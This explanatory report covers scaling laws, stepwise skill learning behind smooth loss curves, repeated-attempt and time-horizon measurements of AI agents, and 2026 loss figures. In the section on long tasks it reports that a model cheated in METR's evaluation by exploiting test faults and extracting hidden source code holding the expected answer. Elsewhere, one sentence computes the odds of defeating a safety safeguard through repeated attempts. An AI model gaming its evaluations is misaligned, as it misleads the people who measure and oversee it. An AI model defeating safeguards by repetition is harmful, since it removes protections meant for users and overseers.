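Induction heads are the best counterexample to the objection, because they form abruptly in real language models trained on real text. Even where a smooth measure exists, it may be hard to find in time. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post by one of the researchers behind the parity work, notes that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it.

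### Training time and model size

A model can learn a skill suddenly during training without there being a jump between small and large models. Induction heads appear after about the same number of tokens in a model with 50 million parameters as in one with 7 billion, if the batches are the same. By then, the larger model has used 140 times as much compute. If both models train for long enough, both learn the skill, and a chart of finished models shows no jump.

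A one-layer model cannot form induction heads, however long it trains. This may be why Kaplan and colleagues found a bump in their loss curve at the point where the best networks went from one layer to two.

A jump between sizes can also come from stopping training at a fixed point. In the parity experiments, wider networks learned in fewer steps, though the benefit levelled off beyond a certain width. Suppose four networks of increasing width need 12,000, 10,500, 9,500 and 9,000 steps to learn a skill. If a researcher stops them all at 10,000 steps, only the two larger ones succeed, so the skill seems to require a certain size. With another 2,000 steps, all four would succeed. But if the small networks keep forgetting a rare skill, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, longer training on the same mixture of data won't help.

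## How many sudden steps add up to a smooth loss curve

Induction heads leave a visible bump in the training loss because repeated text is common, so this one skill helps with a large share of tokens. A skill that helps with one token in a million would leave no visible mark, however suddenly the model learned it. If a model learns thousands of skills, each abruptly but at a different time, the average loss could still fall smoothly.

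### A list of skills from common to rare

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most useful skills first. They also assume that the share of tokens that need the k-th skill follows a power law:

p_k = k^(−(a+1)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest case, each token needs exactly one skill. It adds one unit of loss above the floor if the model lacks that skill and nothing if the model has it. Once the model has learned the first n skills, the loss above the floor is the share of tokens that need the others:

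p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ n^(−a) / (aZ)

The right-hand side replaces the sum with the area under the curve k^(−(a+1)) from n onwards, which is n^(−a)/a. The loss above the floor is therefore a power law in the number of skills. For a = 1, Z is about 1.645, and the exact sums are as follows.

| Skills learned | Loss above the floor | Tokens that need the next skill | Fall in that loss when the model learns it |
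|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60.8% | 61% |
| 1 | 0.392 | 15.2% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.0579 | 0.50% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.00605 | 0.0060% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.000608 | 0.00006% | 0.1% |

From ten skills onwards, the loss falls to about a tenth each time the number of skills grows tenfold. Every step is as sudden as the first, but after n skills the next one removes only about a/n of the remaining loss, where a is the exponent of the power law, so the steps soon become too small to see. Real language models have much smaller exponents. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for the Pythia models, at which halving the loss above the floor takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

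*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) had reached a similar result two years earlier with a program that only memorises. The program labels an item correctly only if it has seen that item before. The probability that it hasn't seen an item of frequency p after D examples is (1 − p)^D, so its expected error is the sum of p(1 − p)^D over all items. Suppose the frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do. If the k-th most common item has frequency proportional to k^(−(a+1)), the error falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). With 1,000 equally common items, the error instead decays exponentially, halving every 693 examples.

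### Skills, parameters and data

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. A model with N parameters then has room for a number of skills proportional to N, and its loss above the floor falls as N^(−a).

For data, they assume that a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a skill. If that number is 100 and a = 1, learning the 10th skill takes about 16,000 training examples and learning the 100th takes about 1.6 million, so learning ten times as many skills takes a hundred times as much data. In general, the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)), with the same exponent as Hutter's.

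The exponent for data should therefore always be smaller than the exponent for parameters. From Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.071, but he and his colleagues measured 0.095. From Hoffmann's published parameter exponent of 0.34, it predicts 0.25 for data, fairly close to the published 0.28. The corrected exponents from Besiroglu's replication fit worse. The parameter exponent is 0.348, so the model predicts 0.26 for data, but the replication found 0.366. Michaud and colleagues considered the exponents from earlier studies too messy to settle the matter, but the corrected ones count against this simple version of the model. One likely reason is that it treats parameters only as storage space, while larger networks, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, also learn more from the same data.

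### Many parity tasks at once

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a task where they knew the skills and their frequencies. They trained a small network on 500 versions of the parity problem, each with its own three secret positions among 100 bits and a label identifying the version. The frequencies followed the power law with a = 0.4. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, and the drops came roughly in order of frequency, from most to least common. The average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

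However, the loss fell as the number of training steps to the power −0.45, not the predicted −0.29. Rare versions took less time to learn than expected, since learning time grew as p^(−0.81) rather than p^(−1). That alone would give an exponent of about −0.35. Part of the remaining difference may come from the list ending at 500, because the loss falls faster than a power law when few versions are left to learn.

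Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, explained why the loss on each version has this shape. In their simplified model, the strength of a skill is the product of two parameters, each of which speeds up the other's growth, like the weights in Barak's simplified parity network. Here, though, growth slows again as the skill approaches full strength. As a fraction of full strength, the skill after T training steps is

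r = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) × e^(−cpT))

Here r₀ is the starting strength, p is the skill's frequency and c depends on the learning rate. Because p and T appear only as a product, a skill that is ten times as rare takes ten times as long to follow the same S-shaped curve. If r₀ is 0.001, the strength reaches 10 percent when cpT = 4.7 and 90 percent when cpT = 9.1, so training time less than doubles between these two levels, whatever the skill's frequency.

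Adding up the skills gives the same power laws as before for parameters, data and training time. If the developer splits compute optimally between model size and training time, the loss falls as compute to the power −a/(a+2).

Nam and colleagues calibrated the model on a network that learned one parity task, then used the model to predict when another network would learn each of five such tasks. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* reports that a two-layer network needed about 800 examples of a task to learn it. With a = 0.6, this requires about 1,350 examples in total for the most common task and 17,700 for the rarest. The real networks began to learn the tasks at about the predicted times but took longer to finish. As the amount of data grew, they improved more abruptly than the model predicted. The model was less reliable at predicting the effect of network width,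 because networks sometimes used their limited capacity on a rarer task.

### When a model learns each token

Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of skills, so Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual tokens instead in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They treated each occurrence of a word separately because predicting it depends on the text before it. In over 110 runs, they trained language models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, and examined the loss along three axes.

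| Horizontal axis | Models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | one model with 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs of a model with 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models with about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens each |

For each token in a test set, they fitted the loss at point x on the axis with an S-shaped curve:

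loss = final level + drop × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−s(x − τ))))

The learning time τ is the midpoint of the drop in a token's loss, and s is the steepness of that drop. Across runs with different random seeds, the loss on the same token tended to drop at similar times. It dropped earlier for common tokens than for rare ones, and earlier for tokens that the model could predict from a few preceding words than for those that needed a long passage. On average, the drop came early for tokens in books, papers and general web pages, and last for tokens in computer code.

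Most tokens had early learning times, and the number with later ones fell off approximately as a power law. To test whether this distribution explained the total loss curve, Wang and colleagues replaced each token's drop with one of average shape at the same learning time, then added the drops together. The result closely matched the slope of the real loss curve on all three axes, so the timing of the drops mattered much more to the total than differences in their size or steepness. In further tests with a model of 19 million parameters, the reconstruction accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the slope, across several collections of text and two ways of splitting text into tokens.

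Next, they used the learning times to change the mixture of training text. They estimated learning times for a billion tokens of candidate text and ranked the passages by the share of their tokens that a 290-million-parameter model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked. The loss on test text fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture. This figure excludes the compute for the first run, which a developer would have to spread over several later runs to save compute overall.

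Their best evidence that the data shape the curve comes from artificial arithmetic problems that came in ten lengths and had one-token answers. When all lengths were equally common, the loss on the answers still dropped one length at a time, starting with the shortest, but the total loss fell almost in a straight line for most of training, unlike the power law they had found in ordinary text. In another experiment, they gave an extra 10 percentage points of the training mixture to problems that the model was about to learn. The model then reached a target 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, depending on how far training had gone. The drops came earlier but were no larger, as the theory implies.

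### Do the drops show separate skills?

Any noisy falling curve has a best-fitting S-curve, and therefore a learning time, even if it falls gradually. The fitted drops also look alike partly because they all come from one formula. Wang and colleagues present the S-curve as a tool for locating the main drop and don't claim that learning follows it exactly. But they reject gradual power laws for single tokens based mainly on representative examples.

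*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, by contrast, reports that the loss curves of individual tokens in OLMo-2 language models were noisy and had no obvious common shape, and that a power law fitted many of them well. A clean power law appeared only after averaging over many tokens. Wang and colleagues themselves fitted power laws to whole passages in a later version of their training method, which reached the same loss about 1.12 times as fast as ordinary training. Their practical gains therefore don't depend on every token following an S-curve.

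A sudden drop in loss on one token also doesn't necessarily reflect a single skill. To continue a conversation between two physicists, for instance, a model may need grammar, the topic so far and some physics. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than one. They call such tokens polygenic, a term from genetics for traits that depend on many genes. An S-curve fitted to a polygenic token captures only the main drop. They also admit that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one run per model size. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

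The token results also don't match the solvable model. In Nam's formula, a skill learned ten times as late also takes ten times as long to learn, whereas Wang's drops had similar widths early and late in training. At least one of the two is too simple a description of how language models learn.

Michaud and colleagues tried to measure the frequencies of skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank as a power law with exponent −1.24, compared with −1.083 inferred from the loss curve.

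They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result fits any a from about 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the loss takes over 30 million times as many skills if a is 0.04, and about five times as many if it is 0.44. On the parity tasks, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1. The result is therefore very weak evidence for the theory. Baherwani and colleagues provide better support, having linked sudden drops in the loss to attention patterns that the network learned abruptly.

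### Other routes to the same curve

A smooth total loss curve can't show whether individual skills are learned suddenly or gradually. Suppose the loss on a skill of frequency p depends only on p × T, and falls quickly enough once p × T is large. With power-law frequencies, the total loss then falls as T^(−a/(a+1)) in both cases, and only the constant in front differs. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same exponents from a model in which networks seem to learn skills gradually and in parallel.

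A power law in the loss does not prove that skills have power-law frequencies. Barkeshli and colleagues found a power law in the loss using random graphs that had no power-law structure. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) used artificial data built from nested rules. In classification tasks, replacing equally common rules with Zipf-distributed ones changed the learning curve from an S-shape to a power law. In next-token prediction, the curve was already a power law with equally common rules, and switching to Zipf-distributed rules did not change its long-run exponent.

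Another explanation is that softmax and the loss formula together weaken the training signal as a model becomes confident in the right answers. Language models use softmax for both output probabilities and attention. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that this weakening can make the loss fall as a power of training time, with exponent −1/3. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same exponent in small models when a softmax layer learns sharply concentrated probabilities, and suggests that attention has this effect in language models.

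The quantization model also gives an exponent of −1/3 for training time if a = 0.5, so the exponent alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. A better test is to change the data while keeping the training method fixed. When Wang's arithmetic experiment did this, the shape of the loss curve changed, which suggests that the data was the cause in that task. Both mechanisms could contribute in ordinary language models.

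### Forecasting the total and forecasting a skill

If the quantization model is right, a forecaster can extend the loss curve without knowing any of the skills behind it. The forecast works as long as the frequencies of rarer skills keep following the same power law. If they start to fall faster or more slowly, the slope of the loss curve changes too.

To predict when a particular skill will appear, a forecaster needs to know its frequency. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often the skill would help to predict the training text. The estimate must be accurate, because in Nam's model the compute needed to reach the n-th skill grows as n^(a+2), while the skill's frequency falls as n^(−(a+1)). With a = 0.083, a skill that is half as common takes 3.8 times the compute, and a forecaster who overestimates the frequency threefold will underestimate the compute by a factor of about eight.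 Nobody knows which tokens to count for an ability that no model has yet shown.

On this account, a benchmark score should rise gradually if the skills the benchmark tests differ widely in frequency, and jump if they are about equally common.

Another approach is to predict the order in which skills emerge, rather than when each one emerges. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that this order is stable across families of models, and that a model's internal representations can help predict it. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) warns that an observed order can also reflect how researchers measure success, or that one task includes another.

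The order in which models learn two tasks can depend on the loss that counts as success, even when neither task has a sudden step. Suppose the loss on task A falls as x^(−0.5) and the loss on task B as 0.6 × x^(−0.25), where x is the amount of training. If a loss of 0.5 counts as success, models learn B first, at about x = 2.1 compared with 4 for A. If success requires a loss of 0.1, they learn A first, at x = 100 compared with about 1,300 for B.

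Wang and colleagues also compared the order in which a network learned the same arithmetic problems from two different training mixtures. The two orders had a correlation of 0.87, but they agreed less closely on the problems the network learned late. A forecaster can therefore expect a network to learn easier skills before harder ones, but will have more trouble predicting which of the remaining hard skills it will learn next.

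## Computing power spent while answering, and the length of tasks

A trained model can use more compute on a question by trying it many times or by reasoning for longer before it answers. Compute used this way is called test-time compute. Models also use a lot of it on long tasks, where one mistake can ruin hours of work.

### Many attempts at one problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) had models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times and measured the share that they solved at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. On competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02 percent with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000.

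For most models and tasks, the share solved, c, roughly followed

c = exp(a × k^b)

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants, both negative. The two SWE-bench Lite figures give a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. With these values the formula predicts 27 percent for five attempts, and Brown and colleagues measured 29.6 percent. It also predicts that going from 56 to 83 percent would take another 250-fold increase, to 62,500 attempts.

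These curves have no jumps, and models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis. Using a better model in a family is therefore equivalent to multiplying the number of attempts by a roughly constant factor. The exception was the Pythia family, whose eight models solved none of the competitive programming problems even with 10,000 attempts each. These results are consistent with a success rate of either one in a million or zero.

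The power law in this formula is surprising because the failure rate on a single problem falls exponentially. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains the discrepancy by the differences in difficulty between problems. After many attempts, almost all the remaining failures come from a tail of very hard problems.

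For example, suppose the success rates of the problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), or 9 percent after ten attempts and 1 percent after a hundred. A problem with a success rate of 50 percent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of remaining unsolved after ten attempts. More generally, if the share of problems with a success rate below p shrinks as p^b when p is small, the average failure rate falls as k^(−b). As with a smooth loss curve that combines many skills, the average reveals little about any one item. Forecasting the average requires knowing how many problems are nearly impossible, and a single attempt at each reveals almost nothing about that.

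The same pattern applies to attempts to make a model break its safety rules. If a safeguard stops, on average, 999 of every 1,000 independent attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Extra attempts help only if there is a way to recognise the right answer. Unit tests do this for code and proof checkers do it for formal mathematics. For ordinary maths problems, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using another model to rate the answers. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but the share for which either method selected a correct one rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

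When answers can be checked automatically, several attempts with a weaker model can solve more problems for less money than one attempt with a stronger model. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6 percent of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51. The better choice of model depends on the task. With equal compute, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved more maths problems than one with 70 billion, but the larger model was almost always better at competitive programming.

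### Longer reasoning

Independent attempts waste effort because a model can't use the first nine when it makes the tenth. In a long chain of reasoning, it can use or correct earlier steps. Scores tend to rise in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of tokens used, so costs climb steeply, as Ord pointed out about the chart for o1. Suppose a model scores 30 percent when an answer costs 5 cents, and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. A score of 60 percent then costs $50 per answer, and 70 percent costs $500.

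Ord's arithmetic is right for one model, but new models shift the whole line. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, compares that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The new model scored 72.6 percent at a simulated time of about 40 minutes per task, and the old one scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. The score rose while the time nearly halved, which can't happen by moving along one rising line. With only one point per model, the comparison doesn't show how steeply either model's score rises with extra time. A forecast needs both that slope and the speed at which new models shift the line.

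### From reliable steps to long tasks

The exact-match calculation also works with the length as the unknown. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a model completes a task of L steps half the time when p^L = 0.5, so

L = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.1 | less than 1 |
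| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the feasible task length L is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. A rise from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy looks small on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) makes this argument.

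The assumption of independent steps is doubtful, however. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so they only had to carry out simple steps such as looking up numbers and keeping a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the text in front of them already contained their own earlier ones. Making models larger did not remove this tendency, but letting them reason before each step largely did.

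Errors that cause further errors can create a feedback threshold. If each mistake causes r more on average, one initial mistake leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − r), including the first. This total grows without limit as r approaches 1, which is also the critical value for the average number of links per node in a random network. Error correction counteracts this growth. An agent that notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes raises its effective success rate per step from 99 percent to 99.9 percent.

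### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord measured task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. He proposed that an agent faces a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure for each of those minutes. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

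A testable prediction of the model is that an agent's limit for 80 percent success is about a third of its limit for 50 percent. The model also implies that the limit for 50 percent is 69 times as long as the limit for 99 percent, a gap of about six doublings. If these limits double every seven months, agents will take about three and a half years to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99 percent of the time.

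METR's measurements don't quite fit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, found that the limits for 80 percent success were 4 to 6 times shorter than those for 50 percent. Later analysts therefore fitted a Weibull curve, in which the probability of completing a task of length t is

exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale, κ = 1 means a constant hazard, and a κ below 1 means the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. A κ of 0.8 makes the 80 percent limit 4.1 times shorter than the 50 percent limit, in line with METR's finding. Ord concluded in 2026 that the hazard probably declines during a task.

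Zhao objects that the curve can't show this, because it compares different tasks instead of following a single task. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, and half of the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes while the other half have one of 1,000 minutes. Success drops from 100 to 75 percent as task length rises from 0 to 10 minutes, but by only a third of a percentage point from 100 to 110 minutes, since at that length the agent already fails nearly all the tasks with the shorter half-life. The risk seems to decline although it is constant in every task.

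Real tasks differ in this way. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Repeating the same task helps test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, even if tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the hazard rises during a task, succeeding twice at the shorter task is more likely. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the task length with a 50% chance of success was 2.3 times shorter when four runs all had to succeed than for a single run. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

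Zhao's tests on METR's first dataset suggest that the risk of failure rises during a task for all five leading models. On the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Human time may also be only a loose measure of difficulty, which would produce the same result. Zhao says that only experiments that test one task at several lengths can settle the question. Sinha's experiment did this and also found rising risk, though on tasks much simpler than real software work.

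### METR's time horizons

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve of the agent's success against the logarithm of human time, and the 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long agents work, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

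METR (2026) published new estimates in January from an enlarged set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

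A single exponential fitted to the leading models since 2019 has task length doubling every 196 days. The doubling time falls to 131 days when the fit includes only models since 2023, and to 89 days when it includes only models since 2024. Growth therefore seems to be speeding up.

Some of that bend may come from using human time to measure difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range after GPT-4, but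 their horizons kept growing fast beyond it. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 5.3 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

Epoch AI warns that its evidence for a speed-up comes mainly from programming and mathematics, and that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

By early 2026 the test was nearly too easy to measure the models' horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model succeeds at almost every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 percent lies beyond most of the data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and since May METR has labelled measurements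 above 16 hours unreliable.

Longer tasks are hard to add because someone has to do them first. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because if all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

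Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reported that the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which it cheated.

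*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on November 20 and uses much longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times are still estimates, so the one-week figure is much less certain than the doubling time.

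A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and reward took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The November figures show neither a slowdown nor a further acceleration so far, since 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between METR's earlier estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

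Results differ for work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own staff could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, though, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Graded scores rise with such an improvement even when the count of usable designs stays at zero. There are too few judgment tasks to fit a reliable trend.

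Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap is evidence for METR's warning that results on neat, self-contained tasks overstate what models can do in an ordinary job.

Its size is harder to interpret, because an 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete. If 15 percent of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible and the rest have a constant hazard, the 80 percent horizon shrinks by a factor of 3.7, and if 19 percent are impossible, it shrinks by a factor of 18. Impossible tasks would affect a comparison at 50 percent success much less.

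### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Falling chip prices explain only a small part of this. After removing their effect, and using only openly available models to limit the effect of competition on prices, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms lower the price by a factor of about 3 each year.

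Other estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites work by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI that found falls of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These raw figures also include changes in pricing and a shift of compute from use to training. A developer can train a small model for longer, or on a larger model's answers, and cut the compute needed to run it about tenfold for every 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute. Customers still save money, but part of that saving depends on earlier spending on training.

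Meanwhile, the price of running the best models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the models are larger and reason for longer. New abilities therefore tend to be expensive at first and then become cheap. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three to four years.

A smoothly falling price can make a use viable suddenly. Suppose a task is worth $50 to a firm and a model does it for $2,000. If the price falls sevenfold a year, the firm has no reason to buy until 23 months later, when the price drops below $50. This is a break-even point like Metcalfe's. Across a whole market the change is more gradual, because the task is worth more to some firms than to others. If its value ranges from $5 to $500, the price takes 2.4 years to pass through that range. If cheaper chips were the only source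 of savings, it would take more than eleven years. Fast progress therefore also makes adoption look more like a jump.

When a model's work needs checking, the cost of using it includes the checks as well as the attempts. If an attempt costs a, a check costs v and a share q of attempts succeed, the average cost per success is (a + v)/q. Suppose a person would do a task for $100, and for the model a = $1, v = $20 and q = 0.1. Each success then costs $210 on average, compared with $100 for the person, and making attempts free would lower that only to $200. Raising the success rate to 25 percent would lower it to $84. If an automatic check were free, each success would cost $10 even at the original 10 percent success rate.

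## The loss records OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Loss measures the base model, which has only learned to predict text, whereas benchmarks and time horizons measure finished models, which can write out their reasoning and use tools. The companies that train the leading models track loss closely but had rarely published it, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was still falling smoothly. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki released the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, responded on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

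### Thirteen models and one set of code

OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training text. Two summaries of its post, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026), give the values below. The GPT-5.2 figure is GPT-4's loss minus the reported fall of 0.025.

| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
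|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 0.885 | 41% |
| Unnamed model | 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |

The loss hardly changed for almost three years after GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had a slightly lower loss than GPT-5.2, which came out ten months later. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The loss then fell by 0.110 between February and November 2026.

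These small differences are averages per token, so they add up over a passage. On 100 tokens of typical code, GPT-5.2 assigns the correct text about 12 times the probability GPT-4 does. The model at 0.76 assigns it about 270,000 times the probability GPT-5.2 does.

### A burst of mathematical results

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that when the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in the company's internal chat. On October 6, according to DoNews, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had written. One of them proved that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function never have a real part above 7/8. The following month, Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which states that the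 real part is always exactly 1/2.

A modest fall in loss thus came with a sudden rise in results, but the choice of problems could explain much of the suddenness. Open problems are those that no mathematician has solved, so a model that could prove every known theorem and nothing harder would score zero on a list of them. One wrong step can also ruin a proof. Steady improvement could therefore go unnoticed for a year and then produce many results in a few weeks, particularly if many of the problems were about equally hard.

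It is also unclear how much of the burst is due to lower loss. A new base model usually comes with new post-training, and it may reason for longer on each problem. A fair test would be to give several base models the same post-training and reasoning budget, then try them on problems of graded difficulty, including some that people had already solved. If scores on the easier problems rose gradually as loss fell, the burst would be the part of a smooth trend that people noticed.

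Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Aubard (2026) stresses in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* that this range is an extrapolation and that Pachocki doesn't know what the abilities will be. DoNews adds that Pachocki thinks today's tests may not cover them. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of 50 percent for the correct token, but nothing in the theory of scaling makes 50 percent special.

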